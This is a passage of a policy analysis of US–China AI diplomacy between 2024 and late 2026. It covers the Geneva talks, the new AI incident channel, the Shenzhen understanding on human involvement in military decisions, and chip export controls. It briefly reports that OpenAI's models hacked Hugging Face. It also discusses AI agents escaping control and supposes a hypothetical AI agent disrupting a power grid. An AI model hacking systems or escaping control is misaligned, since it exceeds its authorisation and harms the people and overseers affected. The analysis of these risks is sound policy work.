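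The statement sets no penalty for breaking its promise, and neither country has a known way to verify compliance, because a launch ordered by an officer looks the same from outside as one ordered by software. The promise may still be easy to keep, since few governments would want to give a machine the decision to launch. But a state might automate its retaliation to save time if it were afraid enough of a surprise attack. A believable assurance from its rival might make automation seem less necessary.

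The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the use of AI to detect an incoming attack or advise the people who decide. If an officer launched within minutes because an AI system had mistakenly detected enemy missiles, the decision would still have been under human control in the sense the presidents affirmed.

The two presidents agreed on the statement at a general meeting six months after the AI talks in Geneva, with no further session of those talks in between. Contact between leaders can therefore produce a promise about AI even when no separate AI dialogue is running.

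### More than two years without official AI talks

The next official talks on AI took place in September 2026. Xiao Qian, who is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without such talks when the technology was moving so fast (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

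According to the Asia Society, the Geneva channel and Center's post at the State Department both disappeared when the American administration changed, mainly because of how the channel had been staffed. The gap seems to have begun without either government refusing to talk, since a dialogue that depends on a few officials can end when they leave.

Other contact continued. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and their officials negotiated over trade. That same week, former officials, academics and people from industry met in Beijing for the eighth round of a Track II dialogue, in which participants do not speak for their governments. The text they agreed on, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), lists semiconductors among the subjects but does not commit either government.

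Contact increased in the summer of 2026, after the two presidents agreed in May to start official AI talks. A "Track 1.5" meeting in Beijing on 25 August brought together Chinese government agencies and American participants from outside government. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that AI was on the agenda. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun. Both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies there, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

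Each country also made rules at home. In September 2025 China began requiring labels on AI-generated content, and California passed a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state. Both rules made sense whatever the other country did, so they are closer to what Keohane calls harmony than to cooperation. California's law gives the Chinese government no right to see the incident reports.

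Some restraint came from companies. In September 2026, shortly before the presidents met in Washington, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in the company's AI development, and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei also warned of the danger if Chinese companies eventually pulled ahead. Anthropic could slow down without an agreement with China, but the warning suggests that fear of Chinese competitors may limit how long the slowdown can last.

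During the gap, the two governments had no channel for AI incidents, no shared definition of a serious incident, and no exchange of methods for testing advanced models. All three subjects were still on the agenda in late 2026.

The lack of an incident channel during the gap in talks is weak evidence that talks are necessary. The gap coincided with a change of American government and a trade war, either of which could have prevented an agreement even if AI officials had kept meeting. The two governments also did not set up an incident channel in the months after Geneva, when they still had a channel for talks. And because they can hardly set up a shared line without discussing it, its absence is little evidence about whether they could cooperate in ways that might not require talking. Restraint by one government in response to the other would have been better evidence that they could coordinate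 silently, but neither country paused.

### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. Xinhua's official account, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), reports Guo as saying that the two countries should work together to promote the development of AI and improve its governance. For Beijing, the subject therefore included access to the benefits of AI, which raises the issue of American restrictions on chips.

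The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade consultations in New York, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

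Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (Sing Tao Daily, 2026) describes plans for further talks in Shenzhen and a hotline, and reports that the two sides wanted a common view of risks such as AI agents that escape control.

The governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. The table compares their wording, as reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

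| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New line of communication | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The two versions differ mainly in what they call the technology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese passages on the dialogue and the channel use "AI".

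The difference could matter in an emergency. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, but less capable systems can also cause serious incidents. An official who read the American term that way might decide that a malfunction in an ordinary AI agent did not have to be reported. The two sides could avoid this by defining an incident by the harm it causes or threatens, whatever they call the system responsible.

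Separately, China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research organisation in Beijing, thought this emphasis on working-level and military contact could make the improvement in relations last longer than personal diplomacy between two leaders would.

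### What is not public about the incident channel

Commentators have compared the AI channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline, but much less is known about how it would work. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each government would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

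*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the November agenda by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, lists similar unsettled questions. People close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been short in September, so the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report.

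The rule on what to report affects how much a government can learn from silence. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company disrupts an American power network, and Washington at first thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the disruption was deliberate. Suppose too that a hostile government would falsely call it an accident 40 per cent of the time. The table shows how likely a deliberate attack would then seem, depending on how reliably an innocent government reports its accidents.

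| Chance that an innocent government sends an alert | Estimate of a deliberate attack after an alert | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, under a clear rule | 18% | 56% |
| 50%, under a vague rule | 26% | 34% |

Under the clear rule, an alert is reassuring and silence is alarming. Under the vague rule, neither changes the estimate much, because officials in an innocent government might have decided that the incident did not qualify. However, a clear rule would also make an innocent government look guilty if it was silent because it had not yet noticed the accident. A deadline that starts when a government learns of an incident would be fairer than one that starts with the incident, though the other side could not easily tell when the government found out.

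Such incidents already happen within one country. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. If the target had been a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might have suspected the American government.

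In the United States, an AI developer will often know about an incident before any official does, so the government can warn Beijing quickly only if the developer tells it first. A channel between the two governments therefore also needs a reporting rule inside each country, which is one way domestic law can help international cooperation.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Regular meetings may make cancellation less likely, but they cannot rule it out over an unrelated dispute. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and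 they did not resume until April 2024.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the new dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control.

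Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had used similar words in Washington in September.

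The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his remarks. The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Xi's phrase about human control might be broad enough to include them, but it would also fit a rule for chatbots.

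Bessent's descriptions of the understanding differ. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an offensive using drones that choose their own targets, this would satisfy the last version, because a person launched the operation, but it would break the first if nobody approved each target.

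The word "major" also leaves each country to decide for itself which operations count. Schelling saw the same difficulty in a rule that allowed some gas. "No nuclear launch without a human decision" is a clearer line because any nuclear launch is plainly major. Even an agreed definition would be hard to enforce, since Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI in weapons to remain limited for years.

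It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had suggested it would be held in Shenzhen. Neither Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting nor the report of Bessent's remarks after his return mentions such a session. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the session as set for that month. Abiri proposed that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

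In Shenzhen, the presidents also joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes, however, that they set no timetable. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

### What kind of agreement each step is

The steps differ in what they require of the two governments and in whether either government could tell if the other failed to comply.

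| Date | Step | Kind | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva meeting | Exchange of views | Nothing promised |
| November 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Promise | No known way to check |
| May 2026 | Agreement to hold AI talks | Promise to meet | Whether the meeting happens |
| September 2026 | First talks and new dialogue | Exchange of views | Whether sessions continue |
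| September 2026 | AI incident channel | Crisis channel, with its rules unpublished | Whether a warning came, if it learns of the incident another way |
| September 2026 | Plan for a memorandum between the armed forces | Crisis channel, still to be signed when announced | Whether the other side answers |
| November 2026 | Reported understanding on military decisions | Promise, described publicly by the American side | No known way to check |

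None of these steps is a binding commitment in the sense used earlier, because the published terms include no penalty for a breach and do not make one impossible. None is a verified limit either. The easiest promises to check are those to meet and to answer, which do not restrict either country's AI.

The incident channel may be valuable even without any limit on AI. Like the original hotline, it does not require the two governments to trust each other's promises about weapons. It addresses the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack, which a freeze on new models would not remove. But it would do little to prevent a race in which each government already knows what the other is doing.

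### The case for talking

The Center for International Security and Strategy argues that the major powers distrust each other so deeply that they could easily mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for deliberate escalation. It adds that AI may let small groups do biological harm that once required a state laboratory, and that neither the United States nor China gains from this danger. The two countries need a crisis channel for the first problem and shared methods of finding and closing gaps in safeguards for the second. Officials would have to discuss those methods well before an emergency.

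An analyst quoted by China Daily compares this with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely. He would limit cooperation to shared risks such as AI-enabled crime and attacks by non-state groups, and calls it "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession. That description fits a warning about a criminal group better than a warning about an accident in a state's own laboratory, because reporting the accident also reveals a weakness.

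*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials want the talks partly because they would show Washington China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That prospect may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send diplomats who know little about the technology, as it did to Geneva. The knowledge might not make either country safer, because in the model by Roussel and colleagues, learning who is ahead can push a trailing state into a race.

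### Chips for promises

According to Roytburg, one of Xi's main requests in September was that the United States loosen its controls on advanced chips. Washington fears that China will offer promises about safety in return for chips. Such a trade would be hard to make fair because the chips would keep working after China had broken its promise. The United States could deliver chips in stages and stop if China cheated, but only if it could detect the cheating. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions would therefore be a poor exchange for chips, because violations would be hard to detect.

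The structure of the talks makes such a trade easier to propose. Bessent and He discussed AI within their trade consultations, so the same officials were negotiating over tariffs and hearing about runaway agents. Brookings lists the relationship between the AI dialogue and chip controls among the questions the two sides need to settle. Separating AI from trade would also make a trade dispute less likely to stop the AI dialogue. A dispute over one subject can stop talks on another, as when China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

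On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls and extended them to data centres in other countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own. If he was right, China would concede little in return for more H200s, and only access to better chips would be a serious offer.

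The timing reassured American critics that Trump was not trading chips for verbal assurances, but it also fitted the Chinese suspicion that the United States wants to hold China back. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). New chip controls did not stop this meeting, so Beijing does not always make contact conditional on American restraint. But Xi may have tolerated the controls to avoid spoiling a summit he was hosting, and it is less certain that lower-level AI talks would survive similar pressure.

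### Containment and global rules

Beijing suspects that safety rules will become another way to deny China technology. Pakistan's representative made this argument to the UN Security Council in September, warning that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to have a say in discussions of AI.

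The suspicion has a practical basis. Rules that require extensive testing before release are easiest for rich companies to meet, and most of the leading closed models are American. A rule requiring every developer to keep control of a model after release would also hurt China more, because many Chinese companies publish models for anyone to download. Incident reporting is less biased in this way, since it applies after something has gone wrong and does not restrict who may develop what.

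Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his Washington meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg sees a gap between Trump's public position and Bessent's private talks.

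An alert channel between two countries is not a global rule and does not require either to slow down, so a president who wants no new guardrails could accept one. The same president could still reject the next step, which Amodei proposed to the Security Council. He asked it to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to build ways for governments to verify one another's commitments.

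Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing, which makes aggressive joint action hard. Trump has expressed the competitive motive more simply, saying "Whoever wins with AI wins." A government that believes this will see little value in limiting its own work, but it may still want the other side to call if one of that side's AI systems escapes.

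Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If they let the truce lapse, the AI dialogue will have to continue without the trade talks in which it began.
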